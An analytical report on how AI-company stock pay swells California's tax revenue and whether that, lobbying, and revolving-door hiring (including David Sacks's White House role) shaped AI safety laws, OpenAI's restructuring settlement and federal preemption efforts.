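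Suppose 1,000 of an engineer's stock units vest when the share price is $100. The engineer has earned $100,000. California employers usually withhold 10.23% of stock pay for state tax, so the state receives $10,230. If the share price were $70, the state would receive $7,161, or 30% less, though the engineer had done the same work.

An IPO can make several years of this pay taxable at once. Staff at a private company can't easily sell shares to cover a tax bill, so many private companies issue units that vest only after an event such as an IPO. But The Next Web reports that many SpaceX employees had units that vested through employment alone, so they had been paying tax on them for years. Private sales of employees' shares, such as a $6.6 billion sale at OpenAI, also bring in some of the tax early, leaving less to collect at the IPO.

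The top 1% of California earners, about 176,000 tax returns, paid 50% of the state's income tax in 2021 and nearly 37% in 2023. Their tax bill fell 40% in 2022, while the state's economy was flat. General Fund revenue from capital gains fell from $36 billion in 2021 to $12.7 billion in 2023. The state constitution requires California to save part of this revenue in good years, which reduces the swings in revenue but doesn't eliminate them.

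Facebook's IPO in May 2012 is the best-known precedent. Days before the offering, Governor Jerry Brown's forecasters expected it to bring in $1.9 billion in tax over about 13 months, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO commentary on Facebook IPO and state revenue forecasts* (2012) put the figure at $2.1 billion. Most of the employees' stock units were due to vest about six months after the offering. Brown's forecasters assumed a share price of $35 at that time and the LAO assumed $45, but the price was $23.21, according to Hartford Business Journal. California collected $1.3 billion, most of it from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, KQED later reported. Both the revenue and the share price were about a third lower than Brown's forecasters had predicted.

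The delay gave the state an interest in Facebook's share price for months after trading began. If a Californian agency had brought a damaging case that summer, it would have reduced its own government's revenue. However, the LAO put the revenue at stake at less than 2% of the state's forecast total for the year.

### AI shares in the budgets of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the LAO estimated that rising AI shares had added about $11 billion to tax collections, but that required spending on schools and reserves would absorb nearly all of it (Bloomberg Government, *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion*, 2025). The LAO still expected a deficit of $18 billion. Newsom's budget, which assumed higher income tax revenue, put the gap at $2.9 billion (Capitol Weekly). By May 2026 revenue was running $16.5 billion above projections, and Newsom could present a revised budget with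 no deficit for that year or the next. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this gave Newsom, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, more room to protect programmes that Democratic voters like.

In the same revised budget, the May edition of the State of California's *Revenue Estimates*, the governor's Department of Finance listed possible IPOs by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as a source of extra revenue but left them out of the forecast. Officials did not know when the offerings would happen, what the companies would be worth, or how much employee stock would become taxable. The department estimated that a market fall of more than 20% that lasted through 2026 would cost the state $15 billion to $20 billion within the three-year budget window, even without a recession.

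Anthropic went public in November 2026, and California received about $1 billion in one-time withholding that month, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). At the usual withholding rate, that implies just under $10 billion of taxable stock pay. Stock pay at ten other large technology companies was producing about $14 billion a year in income tax withholding, or 13% of the state total, up from about $10 billion and 10% a year earlier. That stock pay accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding during 2026.

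The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) doesn't expect this to last. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it concluded that the boom "appears to be a speculative bubble". Its main forecast has a deficit of only $2 billion at the end of 2027–28. If the market crashes during 2027, it expects annual deficits above $30 billion, which the state's reserves could not cover. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, gives a figure of $35 billion for 2028–29, which would be a problem for Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. A loss on this scale would have precedents, since earlier major downturns cut income tax revenue by 30% for three years, according to the LAO's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026).

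CalMatters (2026) concludes that California's stake in the AI industry's health has grown along with its dependence on the tax. But the state depends much more on the industry as a whole than on any one company. The General Fund takes in roughly $230 billion a year, so the $1 billion from Anthropic's IPO is less than 0.5% of that. If a lawsuit took 10% off the shares of all ten large companies for a year, the state would lose about $1.4 billion in withholding, plus some capital gains tax. The end of the boom would cost it many times more. An official worried about the budget would therefore have little reason to go easy on any one company, but much more reason to avoid anything that might turn investors against AI in general. A strict safety law could seem like that kind of risk, especially if the companies said it was.

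### The bill Newsom vetoed

They did say so about Senate Bill 1047, which San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), it would also have protected whistleblowers, let the attorney general sue, and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations.

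Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google told them that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator signed a letter warning that vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters (2024). Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, as KQED reported. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and other trade associations and think tanks wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* reproduces part of their letter.

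More than 125 actors, producers and musicians, including Mark Hamill and J.J. Abrams, urged Newsom to sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it, also urged him to sign.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify. It pressed for amendments and got several. One specified that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public, and legislators also removed a proposed enforcement division and a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic then declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account from the bill's supporters, says the company supported it. In a letter to Newsom quoted by Pluribus News, Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely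 outweigh its costs", wording that each side could interpret in its own way.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made three main objections. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. Third, it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Newsom agreed that there was a problem to solve, accepted that California might have to act alone, and pointed to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

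The objection about model size is the weakest of the three. If small models may be equally dangerous, that is a reason to regulate them too, but it doesn't show that large models are safe without rules. The objection about evidence is stronger, because in 2024 people disagreed about what a developer could measure before release, and a ban on "unreasonable" risk would have left courts to resolve that disagreement.

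### The bill Newsom signed

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill a "light-touch approach" built on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

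| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
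| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that caused harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

The largest difference between the bills is who decides what is safe. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a developer had released a dangerous model even if the developer had followed its own protocol. Under SB 53, the developer writes the standard, and the state can penalize the developer for failing to publish it, breaking it, or misleading the public about the risks. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

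Legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030 and set a revenue threshold of $100 million to exempt small startups. The signed law does not require audits, and its more extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by working with the federal government's AI testing centre, but both OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law after he signed it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July version of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted changes. The big developers could accept the law without much difficulty. Transformer's *California's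 latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that it mostly required a few powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, if inconsistently. New York later passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

### Capture, drafting or ambition

Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article about the veto, makes the strongest case for capture. It reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor close to Newsom, lobbied hard against SB 1047 while owning stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. These facts show that the lobbyists had access and motive, but not what Newsom was thinking. Conway's investments are also mixed evidence of motive, since Anthropic had leaned towards the bill.

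Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires a consistent turn away from the public interest, and vetoing one bill then signing another a year later doesn't fit that well. Strictly, the veto wasn't forbearance either, because Newsom refused the state a new power rather than leaving an existing one unused. The industry's influence is easier to see in the content of SB 53, which became law without the mandatory shutdown capability, audits and liability for dangerous releases that opponents of the vetoed bill had defeated.

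Better drafting explains part of the change. SB 53 addressed the objection about evidence, because a working group had written a report and the law would generate more information about how developers test their models. But it did not address the objection about size or distinguish between risky and harmless uses. Newsom had objected to a bill that covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models", then signed one that used the same 10²⁶ threshold and added a revenue test. So two of the three objections in the veto message can't have been decisive, unless Newsom thought they mattered only for a bill with real penalties. He may have thought so, since a poorly targeted requirement to publish documents does less damage than one to stop a release.

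Newsom's national ambitions are the hardest explanation to test, since they fit either decision. A future presidential candidate might veto a bill to keep donors, or sign one to look tough on an unpopular industry. Signing had become more attractive by September 2025, because Congress had passed no AI safety law, the White House wanted to stop states from passing their own, and a Democratic governor could gain by defying it. Ambition may well have influenced the timing, but it would not by itself explain why Newsom wanted the milder text, which companies had been asking for all along.

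### OpenAI's conversion

In October 2025, the month after Newsom signed SB 53, California's attorney general had to decide how hard to press OpenAI over its restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Any returns above the caps were to go to the charity. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and had a legal duty to pursue the charity's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Investors had no say in choosing that mission.

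A charity can't give its property to private owners. In Delaware and California, the attorney general represents the public's interest in charitable assets and can ask a court to stop a deal that transfers them too cheaply. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings had this role because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California's Rob Bonta had it because the charity operated and held assets there. Neither issues a licence for this kind of restructuring, but in practice OpenAI needed their consent because few investors would pay full price for shares that a judge might later cancel.

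The investors wanted the conversion because a capped claim on the profits of a company whose board had no duty to them would have been very hard to sell to the public. Under their contracts, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI hadn't converted within two years, and the Japanese group SoftBank could withhold $10 billion of a later investment if the conversion wasn't complete by the end of 2025. OpenAI met both deadlines, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then called an IPO the company's most likely path.

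In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked their restructuring plans. The company said it had no plans to leave. Altman wrote the following month that he had told Bonta that OpenAI, unlike other companies, would not threaten to leave if sued. On this evidence, executives discussed leaving but perhaps never used it to make a demand, though Bonta could have learned of the discussions from the newspaper. Leaving would also have saved OpenAI's staff less tax than one might expect, because California taxes stock pay according to where employees worked while they earned it. The state would have kept its claim on units already earned there, but lost tax on pay earned after the move and on the capital gains of anyone who moved before selling.

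On 28 October 2025 Bonta and Jennings said that they would not oppose the conversion. In return OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
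- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.
- OpenAI will stay in California.

### Did the attorneys general use their leverage?

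The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, used some of their power over the restructuring. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended the charity's control of the business and left it as a rich shareholder. In May 2025 the company said the charity would stay in control after all, a decision it attributed partly to talks with the two attorneys general. In September 2025, after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that relatives linked to ChatGPT, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that the company's safeguards had not worked and that safety was part of their review. At the time, OpenAI needed their consent to collect billions of dollars, and the public could not yet buy its shares. The SAIC, by contrast, had kept its warning to Alibaba secret at a similar stage.

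Critics think the public's claim on OpenAI's profits was sold for too little in the restructuring. The charity had owned any profits above the caps, and it ended up with roughly a quarter of the company. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how likely enormous profits were, which nobody can calculate with confidence. If OpenAI becomes a very successful company but no more than that, the charity has probably done well, because profits might never have reached the caps. If AI transforms the economy as OpenAI's founders predicted, the charity has given up most of the gain, and its right to extra shares returns only some of it.

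The control provisions have a more obvious weakness, which is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. A Foundation director who wanted to overrule the company on safety would have to overrule colleagues, and often a decision they had helped make as a company director. Several charities and consumer groups had asked for something like a fully separate board, which the attorneys general could have demanded but did not. The attorneys general also did not take the terms to a judge, who would have heard objections in public.

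Delaware is a useful comparison because it collects almost no income tax from OpenAI's employees. Jennings nevertheless accepted substantially the same terms on the same day. If Bonta had been lenient because he feared losing Californian tax revenue, Jennings should have held out for more. The comparison is imperfect because Delaware gets a large part of its budget from fees paid by companies that incorporate there, so it had its own reasons not to frighten them away. The two offices also negotiated side by side. Still, the similar terms suggest that both attorneys general were mainly concerned about the risk of losing in court to a company with plenty of money and a plausible legal case.

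Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the conditions are enforced, because OpenAI gives its notices to the attorneys general privately and the safety committee meets behind closed doors.

SB 53 at least gives outsiders published documents to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the group had misread the framework. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a group that finds a violation can do no more than complain to Bonta's office.

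### Tax revenue as a motive

Tax revenue gives California an incentive to hold back from regulating AI companies, but no public document shows that it affected the veto, the signing of SB 53 or the OpenAI settlement. In his veto message, Newsom first notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and expresses concern about curtailing innovation, but he never mentions the budget. The LAO and the Department of Finance have written a great deal about AI shares, and they advise the state to save the revenue while it lasts.

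The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's promise to stay in California. Bonta presented it as one of the concessions the state had won, although it has little to do with protecting a charity's assets. Bargaining for the promise implies that he valued the company's presence, whether for jobs, tax revenue or prestige. Lindblom thought such considerations would influence officials even without lobbying. But the promise does not show that Bonta accepted weaker terms elsewhere to get it.

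Some evidence points the other way. Newsom vetoed the first bill in 2024 but signed the second in 2025, although the state depended more on AI shares in September 2025 than it had a year earlier. This counts for only a little, because the second bill was much weaker. In May 2026 Newsom also made two proposals that a governor afraid of upsetting the industry would have avoided: extending the sales tax to software, including software used over the internet, and permanently limiting large companies' tax credits. The State of California expected the two measures to raise about $2.6 billion in 2027–28, much of it from technology companies and their customers.

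Better evidence may exist in the analyses that California's Department of Finance routinely prepares before the governor signs or vetoes a bill. If anyone in the administration estimated how much tax revenue SB 1047 would cost the state, the department's analysis of that bill is the first place to look.

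## David Sacks and the movement of staff between AI firms and government

The state of California had a financial stake in AI shares, and so did one of President Trump's own advisers, the venture capitalist David Sacks. He became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025, a post usually called "AI and crypto czar". While in the post, he kept working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, and co-hosting *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. Sacks had made his name at PayPal alongside Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and in 2024 he held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his house in San Francisco.

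Sacks worked for the government and the industry at the same time, whereas most people who move between the two work for one and then the other.

### A part-time post and two waivers

Sacks was a "special government employee", a legal category for experts who advise the government temporarily. They may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period and can keep their outside jobs. Sacks took no government salary. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, objects that he was making policy, not just carrying it out.

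Federal conflict-of-interest law still applied to him. It is a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The term covers decisions about a single company, such as a contract, and rules aimed at one industry. Whoever appoints an official can waive the ban after finding that the official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work.

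The White House gave Sacks two such waivers. The crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever. It let him work on rules for the whole industry but did not clear him to decide a matter about one company he owned. The AI waiver also dated from March, but the White House did not post it online until 13 June, Axios (2025) reported, so for more than ten weeks Sacks was shaping AI policy under terms the public could not read.

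In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), government ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon granted in advance. The comparison is a little unfair, because a valid waiver makes the conduct legal instead of forgiving a crime. But a waiver is valid only if it is based on an honest finding about the size of the investments, and outsiders could not check that finding. The Senate Banking Committee complained in a letter that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. Sacks answered that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. That approval is less reassuring than it would normally be, because Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

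### What Sacks sold and what he kept

In The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (30 November 2025), five reporters analysed Sacks's ethics filings. They counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although the 438 advertised AI products and 41 of them had "AI" in their names. White House officials wrote in one waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but probably would in future.

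According to the White House, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets and were selling their stakes in Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI. It put the total at "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. That figure and the Times's count of 449 remaining stakes can both be true, because the White House counted only companies that it considered a possible conflict, whereas the Times counted every company that promoted AI, however small the stake.

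Neither figure measures how much Sacks stood to gain. Almost every software company advertised AI by late 2025, so the count of 449 includes many firms that AI policy would barely affect. The filings did not give the value of the stakes he kept. They also gave no dates for the sales, so outsiders could not tell whether he had sold before or after a policy moved the price.

The clearest link between a policy and one of Sacks's holdings was in crypto. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to stay at one dollar. BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers, advertised that its service fitted the new rules and filed for an IPO in September. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained "no specific benefit for BitGo". Most laws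 that favour a whole industry contain no specific benefit for one company, and the waiver allowed Sacks to work on such laws. But Congress passed the act with votes from both parties, so its passage can be explained without Sacks's stake.

Other officials sometimes restrained him. Sacks wanted *All-In* to host the July 2025 summit at which Trump presented his AI Action Plan. The podcast offered each sponsor access to a private reception and other events for $1 million. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, stepped in to stop the podcast from being the only host, according to two people who spoke to the Times. Sacks's spokeswoman said that the reception never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the summit.

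Sacks called the investigation a "nothing burger", as quoted in *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. He also said on his podcast that government service had cost him a lot of money, which may well be true, since anyone who sold xAI shares in 2025 missed a steep rise. But he still had a financial interest in the shares he kept.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics, told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" than his financial interests. Sacks may have been sincere in his opinions about regulation, since many investors who held no office shared them. But he had spent years investing based on his beliefs, so it is hard to tell those beliefs apart from his financial interests.

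### Influence without the post

Sacks's time as czar ended in March 2026, though the first reports conflicted. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a White House adviser as saying that Sacks would keep his duties. AllMind AI's *White House AI czar Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role* reported that he was leaving because he had reached the 130-day limit. Democrats in Congress had already asked in September 2025 whether he had exceeded it, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). If Sacks had worked every weekday from Trump's inauguration, he would have reached the limit by late July 2025. To stay within it for a full year, he could have worked only about half of all weekdays.

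Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose first members the White House announced on 25 March. They included Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The Revolving Door Project counted 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The council writes reports and recommendations but cannot give orders to an agency.

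Sacks nevertheless kept his access to the president. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in May 2026, officials considered a 90-day government review of frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long and could let China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan. A White House spokesman said that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

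This episode is better evidence of influence than the investment count, because it connects Sacks's advice to a particular change in policy. Company executives were making the same argument, however, so it does not show how much of the change was due to him. It also exposes a gap in the ethics rules, because Sacks needed a waiver to work on AI policy as czar, but a private citizen can telephone the president without one, whatever shares he owns.

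Wiles coordinated AI policy in the White House for about eight months, until she left as chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In September Trump promised a new AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's image. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force" (GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*).

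### The campaign against state AI laws

Sacks had his clearest influence on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the provision by tying it to federal broadband grants. Republican governors objected, as did attorneys general from both parties, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

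Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order gave Sacks a role in advising which laws to challenge and in drafting a bill for Congress.

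Sacks "mostly wrote" the order, according to Politico's reporting as summarised by ExecutiveGov. Michigan Public reports that the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for preemption for months, a majority of the House had already voted for a stronger version, and Trump himself had called for a single federal standard in July. There would probably still have been a campaign in Congress without Sacks, but the decision to go around Congress after two defeats looks more like his own contribution.

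The order could have helped Craft's companies, but each would have gained only a little, along with thousands of others, so the possible gain is weak evidence that Sacks acted for money. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and Sacks was selling his stakes in companies of that kind. Craft's remaining stakes were mostly in smaller companies, which were more at risk from laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in areas like hiring and lending. Andreessen made the same point when he called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer".

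Sacks gave innovation and China as his reasons. In October 2025 he had also accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed the company for the wave of state laws. He was complaining that rules protect large firms from small ones, a view that a startup investor might sincerely hold and also profit from. The BusinessWorld column *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) questioned the argument about China, because the same administration was willing to let American companies sell chips there. Sacks supported both policies. He had also recently written that a reversal in AI investment would risk recession.

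By seeking preemption, the federal government was trying to stop states from using their powers, which is not quite the same as forbearance, where a government leaves its own powers unused. But preemption could make forbearance easier to hide, because no state attorney general could then act on evidence that a federal agency had ignored.

The results so far have been modest. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order. In March 2026 Trump published a legislative framework for AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says it covers children, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. Congress had not enacted the framework by August, when OpenAI was still lobbying for preemption.

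### Counting conflicts at the Commerce Department

Sacks is one man, and an unusually rich one. Two advocacy groups have tried to measure how common such ties are.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate influence, examined the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and promotes sales of American AI abroad. In *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, Everson and Pasternak (2026) used a script from Anthropic's model Claude to download the financial disclosures of 112 Trump appointees. They read the forms for the most serious apparent conflicts of interest and checked each official's current job. They identified significant conflicts for 30 of the 112 officials (27%).

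That figure depends heavily on the two authors' judgment, because they set no fixed test for what counted as significant. They acknowledge that revolving-door officials are nothing new at the department, but they did not apply the same method to an earlier administration, so 27% could be high or normal. The examples also vary in strength. One official had lobbied for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which is mainly a scientific society. Another had advised Scale AI, an AI data company, but now handles international affairs at the agency for oceans and weather.

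The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is a much stronger case. Lutnick promoted the construction of AI data centres while his son sat on the board of Newmark, a property company that had arranged more than $25 billion of data-centre deals. Lutnick had sold his stake in his financial firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, to trusts for his children, two of whom run it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that licenses technology exports, had represented more than 50 clients, including Meta, as a lawyer. These are good reasons to watch both men's decisions, but Everson and Pasternak do not identify any case where either declined to enforce a rule against an AI company.

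### From government to AI companies

Staff also move from government to AI firms. By 3 August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that opposes corporate influence over the executive branch, had found 98 former senior Biden administration officials working in the AI industry (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). Nine days later its count was over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir (*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, 2026). The group wants the next Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior jobs, especially those that involve AI policy or government purchasing.

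The group searched for former officials at AI companies, chipmakers, defence firms, lobbying groups, consultancies and investors in AI. It did not count how many of their colleagues went to banks, hospitals or universities, so the total cannot show that AI companies hire an unusual share of them. The group concedes that some of the officials it found had little choice about leaving, because the Trump administration pushed out career staff as well as political appointees. The jobs these officials took are more informative than the total. Katrina Mulligan, formerly of the Defense Department, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Contacts matter at least as much as technical knowledge in jobs like these.

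Companies change whom they hire when a new administration takes office. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that Anthropic's recruitment of Biden staff in early 2025 annoyed Trump officials working on AI, and that by June the company was close to hiring a Republican to lead its government relations. By October 2026, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board (财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026)). OpenAI hired Dean Ball, whom the Revolving Door Project names as the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. Staff have also moved into government. Asia Times lists three Andreessen Horowitz alumni in the Trump administration, including Sriram Krishnan, who became a senior adviser on AI policy.

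The Biden administration also had outside ties. Ben Buchanan worked there on AI while Georgetown University kept paying his salary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. His centre at Georgetown got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. This tie is much more remote than Sacks's, because the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month and Buchanan did not own the Anthropic shares.

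Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. In office, he had hosted the first international AI safety summit and created the government institute that tests companies' models. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs saw a risk that he would give the companies unfair access to government. It advised him not to lobby ministers or officials for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. The committee had no power to punish him for ignoring its advice, and the government abolished it in October 2025.

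### What studies of other industries found

Appointment counts cannot show whether officials behave differently because of a past or future employer. Economists have tested this in fields with many similar decisions to compare, and their results conflict.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen used American lobbying records from 1998 to 2008 to study what clients pay for when they hire a former congressional aide. When a senator leaves office, lobbyists who once worked for that senator keep their knowledge of policy but lose a powerful contact. Their revenue fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on important committees. Clients were therefore paying partly for access. The remaining 76% was not necessarily payment for expertise, because lobbyists also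 have other contacts.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who often leave to join firms whose applications they have handled. They compared how examiners treated a future employer with how they treated other applicants, and with how their colleagues treated that employer. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, particularly in years when those firms were recruiting. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them less often.

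*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two colleagues, presents contrary evidence. They followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether it sued the chief executive, and whether criminal charges followed. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had on average been tougher than those who did not, probably because winning hard cases shows law firms that a lawyer is good. The pattern did not hold for every group of lawyers, and some groups showed signs of leniency.

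The difference probably depends on what the future employer wants. Law firms want skilled litigators, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill publicly by fighting a case hard. Patent applicants want their patents granted, which gives an examiner who hopes to work for one a reason to be lenient. An official who tests AI models for dangerous abilities may be closer to the SEC lawyers, because AI companies need people who can find flaws. An official who decides whether to open a case against one company is closer to the patent examiners. Neither model fits Sacks, who didn't need a future job but did have an investment portfolio. None of these studies measures the effect of an official's investments.

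### Getting the expertise without the conflict

Governments have a good reason to hire from AI companies: few people elsewhere have trained or tested a frontier model. An agency that refuses to hire from industry may have to rely on what companies choose to tell it, which is a worse kind of dependence. The Trump administration has responded with the US Tech Force, which partners with technology companies to bring engineers into government for two years, after which they can work for those companies (TechRepublic's *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'*). This should help with the shortage, but the engineers will know from the start which companies might hire them next.

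| Safeguard | What it does | Likely cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares, with the tax on gains deferred | Removes the stake before decisions begin | Low |
| Prompt publication of waivers, values and sale dates | Lets outsiders check the official account | Very low |
| Two years off matters involving former employers and clients | Separates officials from old colleagues' cases | Moderate |
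| Ban on lobbying former colleagues | Makes contacts less valuable to employers | Low |
| Four-year ban on jobs with giant corporations | Removes the job as a reward | High |

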